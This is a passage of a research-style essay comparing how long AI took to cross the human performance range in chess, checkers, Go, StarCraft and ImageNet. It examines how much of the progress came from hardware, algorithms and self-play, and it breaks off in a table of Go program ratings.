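# Why AI crossed the human range in some domains within years and in others over decades

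## What has to be explained and how the causes can be told apart

Since the 1950s computers have overtaken people at one intellectual task after another, from board games to graduate-level science questions. The human range in a domain runs from the performance of a beginner to that of the best human, and machines cross it as they improve from the bottom to the top. Some crossings have taken about half a century and others only a few years.

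Most of the published crossing times come from AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the past pace of AI. The estimate is about 49 years for chess (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), about 38 for checkers (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and more than 30 for Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). It is about 21 years for StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), but only three for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs have to sort into categories (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

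| Domain | Machines pass beginner level | Machines reach the upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

These dates are approximate, and the evidence for the beginner end is particularly thin. For chess, AI Impacts took the 1957 level from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. The 2006 date is firmer, because in that year the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, stood at 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher overall rating. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people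 who write game-playing programs. The upper end is a 5–0 win over a professional who placed around 13th in that year's championship circuit, so reaching the level of the best player would have taken longer.

ImageNet has a different weakness: the top of its human range is probably much too low, which shortens the measured crossing. AI Impacts set the lower end by asking five people to try the task. It took the upper end from the best human score on record, an error rate of 5.1% by one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. Hardly anyone practises sorting ImageNet photographs, and someone with years of training would probably do much better. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project modelled on the AI Impacts pages, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program made about half as many errors.

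More recent crossings look shorter still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests on which AI models have passed human experts and found that the passage repeatedly took one to two years. One such test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions assembled in late 2023. Experts with or near a PhD scored 65% and the best model at the time scored 39%, but models passed the experts within roughly a year. That year covers only the rise from well below expert to expert, whereas chess's 49 years cover the rise from beginner to world's best. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, allows a closer comparison. It pooled technical and scientific tests and estimated that models passed average humans in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025. Even on this broader measure the crossing is far shorter than in chess,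 though the top individual performers were still ahead in 2025.

### Where the clock starts

How long AI took to cross the human range in Go depends heavily on the starting point. It took more than three decades counting from the 1980s, when programs were already better than human beginners. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two shorter figures: twenty years from losing to children who gave the programs a large head start to beating everyone, and six months from never having won a game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. The six-month figure, from late 2015 to March 2016, covers only one program, DeepMind's AlphaGo.

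AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was faster still, passing the best humans after some hours of practice against itself. The discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count those hours as a crossing, because the first chess and Go programs at a low human level had appeared decades before. That seems right for comparing domains, since the hours of one training run leave out the years people spent inventing the method and building the machines. The hours are relevant to the narrower question of how fast AI can progress in a domain once a suitable method and enough hardware exist.

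AI can also take a long time to reach the human range and then cross it quickly. Image classifiers took more than 14 years, by AI Impacts' count, to reach the level of an untrained person, and then three years to cross the human range. The first complete chess program, by contrast, apparently already played at beginner level, and nearly all the time went into crossing the range from there.

### The candidate causes

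Several explanations are on offer for why one crossing is short and another long, and most of them can be true at once.

- Faster and cheaper hardware lets a program carry out more operations for the same money.
- Better algorithms get more performance out of the same operations.
- Self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself, and simulators, which reproduce the rules or behaviour of a domain, supply practice without limit.
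- Large collections of human-made data give a system examples to learn from where it cannot generate its own.
- A verifiable reward, meaning an automatic check of whether an answer is right, tells a system at once whether an attempt succeeded.
- General pretraining on a broad body of text gives a model a head start on many tasks before anyone works on a particular one.
- Well-funded teams bring engineers and large machines to a problem that a few academics had worked on part-time.
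- Prizes and shared tests direct attention to a domain and make progress in it visible.

### Measuring strength: the Elo rating

Comparing these causes requires a scale on which equal steps mean something. In chess that scale is the Elo rating, on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. If D is the stronger player's lead in rating points, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the expected score, to a close approximation, as

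P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points gives P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player can expect 76 points from 100 games. The scale's zero has no meaning and its spacing is a convention; the international chess federation calls the scale arbitrary in its rules (FIDE, 2023). Ratings are valid only among players who meet one another, directly or through common opponents. Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov in 2006 would give an expected score of 57%, but the two ratings came from different lists, and a modest mismatch between the lists would shift the date of the crossing.

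### A worked example

Chess programs choose moves by looking ahead, and each further step multiplies the work. With ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Extra depth therefore costs a constant factor of compute, and strength rises roughly with the logarithm of compute:

R = a + b · log₁₀ C

Here R is the rating, C is the compute available for choosing moves (a form of test-time compute), and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If C grows exponentially, by a factor of g each year, R rises steadily, by b · log₁₀ g points each year.

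Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted this relation to chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that b was 242 points and that compute grew by 38% a year. The formula gives 242 × 0.14, or about 34 points a year, compared with an actual average of 37.6. If the human range runs from 800 to 2,850 points, hardware growth at that rate would take a program across it in about 61 years.

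A larger budget can shorten this in two ways. A team can buy a machine a thousand times bigger and gain 726 points at once, which would take 21 years on the ordinary trend. Or a field can double its compute every year, which adds 73 points a year and reduces the time needed to 28 years.

To put better algorithms into the same sum, they have to be expressed in the same currency. Algorithmic progress is improvement that gives more performance for the same compute, or the same performance for less; Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the second form. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the idea into a number, the compute-equivalent gain. They worked with training compute, the operations spent on producing a model, and the calculation has four steps:

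1. Measure the performance of a system with compute C and without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved system would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

An improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if the unimproved system would need five times the compute to match the improved one. In the chess example, a gain of 10 is worth 242 points, or about seven years of hardware growth. If programmers also halved the compute needed for a given strength every two years, programs would improve by 70 points a year instead of 34 and would cross the human range in 29 years instead of 61.

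The number applies to a particular task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a language model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of instruction-following as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 3,900 would, but gave no improvement on many other language tests.

The compute-equivalent gain can also depend on the amount of compute used. Suppose a new chess program matches the old one at some starting amount of compute, but gains 484 points per tenfold increase where the old one gains 242. At ten times the starting compute, the old program would need ten times as much compute as the new one to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. At a thousand times the starting compute, the gain is 1,000, even though the new program itself hasn't changed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore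 treat the gain as a function of compute and call such improvements scale-dependent. They found evidence of them in language models.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The gain from a scale-dependent improvement cannot be divided cleanly between hardware and software, because it needs both. Most studies measure algorithmic progress as whatever the growth of compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity as the output growth that labour and capital do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this can mislead. The usual model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. The paper considers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) · T, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to use it. It adds that researchers may also have developed algorithms suited to large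 machines precisely because the machines were growing.

The worked example has the same problem. Its figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute comes from a period when later programs had both faster machines and better code, so it may include some gains that came from code. The Deep Blue team assumed about 200 points when planning its hardware. At 242 points, compute accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained per year, leaving a tenth for everything else. At 200 points, it accounts for 28, leaving a quarter.

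Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, traces part of the problem to how AI companies choose the scale of their projects. A laboratory can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute or data to commit. If laboratories with better algorithms run bigger projects, a regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to scale. If better algorithms lead laboratories to use less compute or data, the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when hidden algorithmic quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact sizes depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a bias this large could reverse a conclusion about whether algorithms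 or scale mattered more.

Funding makes the causes even harder to separate. A company that takes up a problem buys machines and hires researchers at about the same time, and may also pay for data or a simulator. If performance then jumps, we can't tell from the timing alone which of these was responsible.

The well-known cases are not a representative sample. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* warns that most of its examples of slow crossings are board games and that other tasks may behave differently. According to Thompson and colleagues, chess and Go drew unusual attention from computer scientists because people saw them as measures of progress against human expertise. Newer tests are biased towards fast crossings because designers want questions that current models get wrong but might soon get right, so measurement often starts when a crossing is already under way.

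### Evidence that helps

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Chess allows a particularly clean version. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes how to run old and new programs on both old and new hardware. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much performance drops. The effects of separate changes can't simply be combined, though. When Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements to language models together, the joint gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

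Regressions cover longer periods and domains where nobody can rerun the past. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in compute explain 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs. They acknowledge that such figures would not normally establish a cause, and base their causal claim on experiments in each field. Weather forecasters, for example, let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Without such experiments, a high percentage may only mean that compute rose at the same time as other factors.

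Comparing two domains helps tell the causes apart when the domains share most causes and differ in one. Chess and Go come fairly close to this. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go, almost the same as in chess, but compute in Go programs doubled every year from 1990, while in chess programs it grew by 38% a year. By the formula above, compute growth alone would add 74 points a year in Go and 34 in chess. Faster growth in compute could therefore explain much of Go's quicker climb, but Go programs also adopted a new search method in 2006, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of compute.

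Some of the closest comparisons are between the skills of a single model, since they all share the same training compute. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) compared models with several levels of human expertise. At the end of August 2026, the leading models were above all these levels in scientific knowledge, but only around the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks such as software projects. Total training compute cannot explain such a gap, which leaves data, rewards and the nature of the tasks as possible causes. The size of the gap is uncertain because human scores on the practical tasks are scarce, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human levels on those tasks considerably lower.

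## Chess: faster machines against better programs

A classical chess program, or engine, looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, evaluates the positions it reaches, and prunes lines that cannot affect its choice. The evaluation is a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The engine works back from the final positions to choose its move, assuming that each side plays as well as it can. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so without pruning, each further ply (one move by one side) would multiply the work by about 35. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level. If the first reply it examines to another move wins the opponent a knight, it can discard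 that move without examining the other replies. This technique, called alpha-beta search, lowers the multiplier to about 6, and later shortcuts, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply, lower it to below 2.

A search of a billion positions reaches about 6 plies if each extra ply multiplies the work by 35, 12 plies if the multiplier is 6, and 30 plies if it is 2. Lowering the multiplier saves more work in deeper searches. Going from 6 to 2 reduces the work of a 5-ply search by a factor of 243, and that of a 10-ply search by a factor of about 59,000. These depths are nominal, since an engine that prunes heavily sometimes misses a move that matters. Even so, better pruning helps a fast machine far more than a slow one, which makes it harder to divide the credit between hardware and software.

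### What compute appears to explain

Thompson and colleagues estimated from 31 programs that chess strength rose by 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. They ran similar regressions in four other domains.

| Domain | Data points | Effect of ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
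| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each range | error falls by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Offshore exploratory drilling by BP | 33 | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing a time trend |

The protein result rests on five systems because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed reported their compute. The drilling result covers only one of four intended companies, and its estimates are hard to take literally. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that would have raised the success rate by 228 percentage points, although the rate cannot exceed 100%. The model offsets this gain with a loss of 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. Because computing power and depletion both rose steadily,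 it is hard to tell from the data how large either effect was.

The same problem is less visible in chess. Suppose ten times the compute adds only 121 points, and better programming adds 17 points a year. At 38% growth a year, compute takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and better programming also adds 121 points in that time. A regression on compute alone would show 242 points per tenfold increase. If both kinds of progress were steady, compute would also explain nearly all the variation, even though half the improvement came from better programming.

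Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this in their conclusion, where they attribute the gains to computing power and, implicitly, to the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Their measure of compute in chess also reflects some software improvements, because they counted the positions an engine examines per second, which depends on the code as well as the machine. Regan describes how programmers began storing the board as 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square, so that an ordinary processor could update a rook's possible moves in two machine cycles. An engine with this improvement examines more positions on the same computer, and the extra positions enter the regression as compute.

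In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues compared changes from one observation to the next, which guards against two series appearing related only because both rise over time. In Go, a tenfold increase in compute was still associated with a gain of 209 points. In chess the estimate fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues describe the relationship as significant in every area, but the chess result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The test is harsh because it requires hardware to have an immediate effect and magnifies errors in individual ratings. The chess result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of compute, but it does mean that much of the 88% reflects the shared upward trend.

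The paper also describes how the Rosetta@home project, which uses volunteers' computers, varied the amount of computation for its protein-folding program while keeping the method fixed. On the hardest class of problems, ten times the computation improved the score by 3% according to the paper's text, but by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale according to its table. Both are well below the 6.7-point gain in the regression across five different systems. Better methods probably account for much of that larger gain.

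### Swapping programs and machines

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more direct test in 2021 and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for carrying it out. The proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Separating out the adaptation requires two matches:

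1. Run the old engine on a computer of its own time, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on a computer of its own time, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Christiano illustrates the two matches with invented numbers. The new engine might win the first with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to win the second. The new software would then have a compute-equivalent gain of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one, and the factor of 100 between them would be due to adaptation. The first match can understate progress, because few people still write engines for very small computers. For a fair comparison, the new engine has to run in the old machine's memory. It should also do without stored openings, endgame tables or learned rules of thumb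 that took more computing to produce than the older programmers had available.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something close to the first match, using Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical engines, as the new program. In 10,000 simulated matches, Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines, while Hippke varied the number of positions it could search. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later, had used 480 special-purpose chess chips. At most, the newer software's advantage equaled a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on older 386 processors, as expected from the arithmetic of pruning.

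Hippke relied on old speed benchmarks instead of running Stockfish on an actual 486. The comparison also assumes a fixed amount of memory, which Hippke concedes may be unrealistic for very old machines. The experiment shows what a 1994 desktop could have run, but leaves open whether programmers could have written Stockfish 8 with 1994 computers. Regan notes that developers now set the weights in an engine's evaluation through massive empirical testing, which takes a great deal of computing.

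In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first set Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish only eight years apart, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), in games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13.

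A good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those years. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which inflated the gap by matching new versions against old ones. The extra compute closed 50% of the gap on the first measure and 30% on the second, and Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of recent progress.

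Hardware's true share is probably lower. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they exclude the gain from the faster machine. If Stockfish 13 gained about as much from the faster processor as Stockfish 3 did, total progress was 379 + 189 = 568 points, and hardware supplied a third of it. With the 631-point gap, hardware's share falls to 23%. The split is similar when measured in compute, since the processor improved by three doublings and the software by the equivalent of five.

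Other comparisons suggest an even larger software gain when an old engine has to reach a modern standard. Regan cites a match in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware 50 times faster. Zhukov (2025) posted the result of a more extreme match in a forum discussion, *The future of computer chess*. Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having a thousand times as much thinking time. The post is weak evidence, but the result fits the diminishing returns that engine testers find when they give one program more compute.

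Some chess programmers object to calling all of this software progress. In the same discussion, Christopher Whittington argued that modern engines rely on techniques that became possible only with fast processors and large memories. Zhukov pointed to ice4, an engine that fits into 4,096 bytes and has a rating of 3,151, so at least some of the newer ideas take little space. But that rating was measured on modern hardware and does not show how well the engine would play at 1980s speed. Matovic (2025), also in *The future of computer chess*, expected that a skilled programmer could adapt a modern engine to an 8-bit home computer and beat the classic programs written for it, but said that hardware and software had evolved together and that nobody can separate them.

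### How compute can explain 88% of the variation and a third of the gain

The regression and the experiments agree fairly well on how many points compute adds. At 242 points per tenfold increase, eight times the compute should add 219 points, and Hippke measured 189. The 88% and the one-third figure measure different things. The 88% describes how closely strength followed compute among programs spread over 62 years, during which compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. The one-third figure is compute's share of the points gained over eight years, when compute grew eightfold. A program's speed could predict its strength very well over the long period even if software had supplied half of the gain, as in the example of 121 points from each.

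Another part of the difference comes from programmers adapting their engines to new machines. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke reported that doubling an engine's compute adds about 300 points when compute is very small, about 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and only about 30 at the high end. Across successive programs, the gain has stayed much steadier, at about 73 points per doubling, because programmers kept writing engines that made good use of the machines then available. The benefit of that work appears as an effect of compute in the regression, but as an effect of software in an experiment that runs an old engine on a new machine.

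The balance between hardware and software also shifts with the period. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, relays a comparison by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty. On the same hardware, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hyatt estimated that each doubling of speed was worth 80 points, so a thousandfold increase in speed over those years would have added 800. Software would then account for about a third of the combined gain. Hyatt thought both totals were probably too high but trusted the ratio.

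Hardware improved much faster in those years. A thousandfold gain over 15 years is nearly 60% a year, whereas the eightfold gain between 2013 and 2021 is about 30% a year. Programmers could therefore account for a larger share of the later progress without becoming more productive. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the computers used for chess also fell after peaking with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997.

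### Checks from outside chess

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a similar balance across a wider set of problems. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace used existing literature to estimate how much a doubling of hardware improved chess and Go programs, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain.

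The result is only as reliable as the estimate for hardware, and Grace describes how such an estimate can go wrong. The computer chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper added 200 points. As evidence, they noted that the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace points out that this would mean software made no progress in those eleven years.

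Outside games, Grace found that hardware supplied about half of the improvement in several physics simulations. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a class of optimisation problems that includes many scheduling tasks, had roughly doubled in speed every year on modern hardware. Grace treats these figures as optimistic because observers had singled out both areas after seeing them improve. In other cases, such as factoring large numbers, the effect of faster hardware could not be separated from that of better programs. The largest number anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold.

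The most complete swap comes from SAT-solving. A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true, or shows that none exists. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three old and three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average they solved the following shares:

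| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The newer computer alone added 13.7 percentage points and the newer solvers alone added 20.5. Together they added 69.2 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Hardware accounts for 20% of the total if the new computer comes first and 70% if the new solvers do. Neither order is more correct, and a single percentage for hardware or software hides the part of the gain that needed both.

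Part of that joint gain may come from tuning new solvers to modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and strong tuning towards modern hardware. By contrast, the old solver Grasp gained little from twenty years of better hardware, going from 73 problems to 76.

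The percentages depend on the chosen problems, which had to be hard enough to test the new solvers without being too hard for the old ones. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If a team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its three solvers solved, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer tie at 124 problems.

### Why the crossing took half a century

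The width of the human range explains much of the delay. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, closing the 2,050-point gap between a rating of 800 and Kasparov's peak takes about 300 million times as much compute. Better software can reduce the compute needed, but even an improvement equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute covers less than a quarter of the gap. Chess programmers made many improvements, but none they found before 2006 was large enough to replace the decades of faster machines.

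Progress was correspondingly steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the ratings of the best programs rose in a roughly straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years, and its causes are mixed. The Swedish rating list moved to faster test computers at about the time a new engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points then, but that two other lists also recorded a large jump without changing their hardware.

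Researchers disagreed beforehand about whether faster search would be enough. Regan recounts that around 1990 Hans Berliner, who had built the chess machine HiTech, and his group ran extensive trials of engines against themselves. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team that went on to build Deep Blue instead projected a rating of 3,400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts. It beat Kasparov in a match but was far below 3,400.

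IBM brought the 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov forward by paying for Deep Blue, a machine that could examine 200 million positions a second. No program on the Swedish computer chess rating list overtook the highest human rating until 2006, and the self-taught AlphaZero did not appear until 2017.

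## Go: a general method reaches a domain that had lagged

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968, about a decade after the first complete chess program, but the methods that took chess programs past Kasparov never came close to matching the best Go players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compares the size of the two games. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, seven times as many as a chess player, and a Go game lasts nearly twice as long. Even with alpha-beta search at its best, each extra ply in Go multiplies the number of positions to search by about 16, so a search of a billion positions reaches only seven or eight plies, compared with 12 in chess.

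A shallow search can work if the program can judge the positions where it stops. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a usable estimate. In Go, all stones have the same value, and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the far side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go.

Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, suggests that the lack of a good way to evaluate positions held Go programs back more than the size of the game did. According to *Learning to Play*, shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷. Yet by 2017, engines built much like chess engines had beaten human shogi champions. Go is larger still, so the comparison is only suggestive.

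### Random games instead of an evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, got around the missing evaluation. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves and notes who won. If Black wins 60 of 100 such rollouts, the position is probably somewhat better for Black. Rollouts alone had produced only weak amateur play in Go. The new method combined them with a growing tree of moves. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves the program has hardly tried. It then adds a new position to the tree, estimates its value with a rollout, and updates the average result of every move on the path. As a result, the program runs more simulations on promising moves and searches them more deeply.

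This method needs only the rules of the game, although the best programs also used patterns learned from expert games. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, was rated 431, while Crazy Stone, a leading program with Monte Carlo tree search, was rated 1,929. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one. The regression on Go programs gave 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the extra processors would be worth about 370 points, or a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest probably came from better methods. The best programs still played only at the level of strong amateurs and needed a head start of several stones against professionals.

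### Networks from image recognition

The next improvement in Go came from convolutional networks, which had transformed image classification in 2012. These networks apply the same learned filters at every point of an image. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains why they suit Go. The rules of Go are the same all over the board, depend on neighbouring points, and don't change when the board is rotated. Chess fits less well because pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

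Two teams tried the idea in 2014. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained networks on expert games. The networks predicted the expert's move in 41% of positions in one collection of games and 44% in another. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network that predicted 55% of expert moves, about as accurate as a strong amateur. It beat GnuGo in 97% of games without looking ahead. They also reported that it matched a program simulating two million positions per move, but it won only 11% of games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that uses Monte Carlo tree search.

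DeepMind's AlphaGo combined networks of this kind with the 2006 search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to rely on rollouts alone. The team first trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself.

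Self-play also made up for a shortage of data. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on the human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 and 0.234.

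The same team measured what each component contributed. On a single machine, a version with rollouts and neither network had a rating of 1,457. Adding only the policy network raised the rating to 2,416, and adding only the value network raised it to 2,077. With both, AlphaGo reached 2,890. The networks therefore added about 1,430 points, although the versions with networks also used eight graphics processors (GPUs) that the basic version did not. Running AlphaGo on many machines, with about 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many ordinary processors, added only another 250 points.

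In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal ones. A version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used neither human games nor rollouts. It had one network with two outputs: a probability p for each move and a value v for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network started with random settings and improved by repeating four steps:

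1. The network takes in the current position and outputs p and v.
2. A tree search of 1,600 simulations builds on these estimates, using the network to evaluate each new position. The share of simulations that go through each move gives an improved set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses its move from π and repeats the process until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
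4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

Within the search, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P the probability the network assigns to it, n the number of simulations that have tried the move, N the number that have passed through the position, and c a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and 60 simulations scores 0.57. A move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.1 and five simulations scores 0.62, so the search tries that one next.

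The training step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Its two terms measure the error in predicting the winner and the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. If the network gives a move a 5% probability and 480 of the 1,600 simulations go through it, the target for that move becomes 30%. If the network rates the position as even and the player to move goes on to win, the target for the value becomes +1. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so each round gives the network a stronger player to imitate.

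After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 in a match.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, applied almost the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program after less than two. When playing chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, generated the games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours.

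### What the loop needs from a domain

The program needs exact rules, because its search has to compute the position that follows each move. It also needs a result that a machine can determine, which took some care even in Go. People end a game once they agree who controls which area, and the usual scoring systems are not well defined if play stops before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a definite score for any final position.

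Simulation must also be fast. At 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require about 1.2 trillion simulations. If each took one second in the real world, training would take about 37,000 years. Silver and colleagues say that the approach applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Weighing algorithm, compute and self-play

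The ratings below come from two DeepMind tournaments with five seconds per move. GnuGo's and Crazy Stone's ratings are from the first, and the rest are from the second. The October 2015 AlphaGo had nearly the same rating in both, 3,140 and 3,144, so the scales are comparable. The ratings are a weaker guide to how the programs compare with people, since nearly all the games were between programs.

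| Program | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 processor | 431 |
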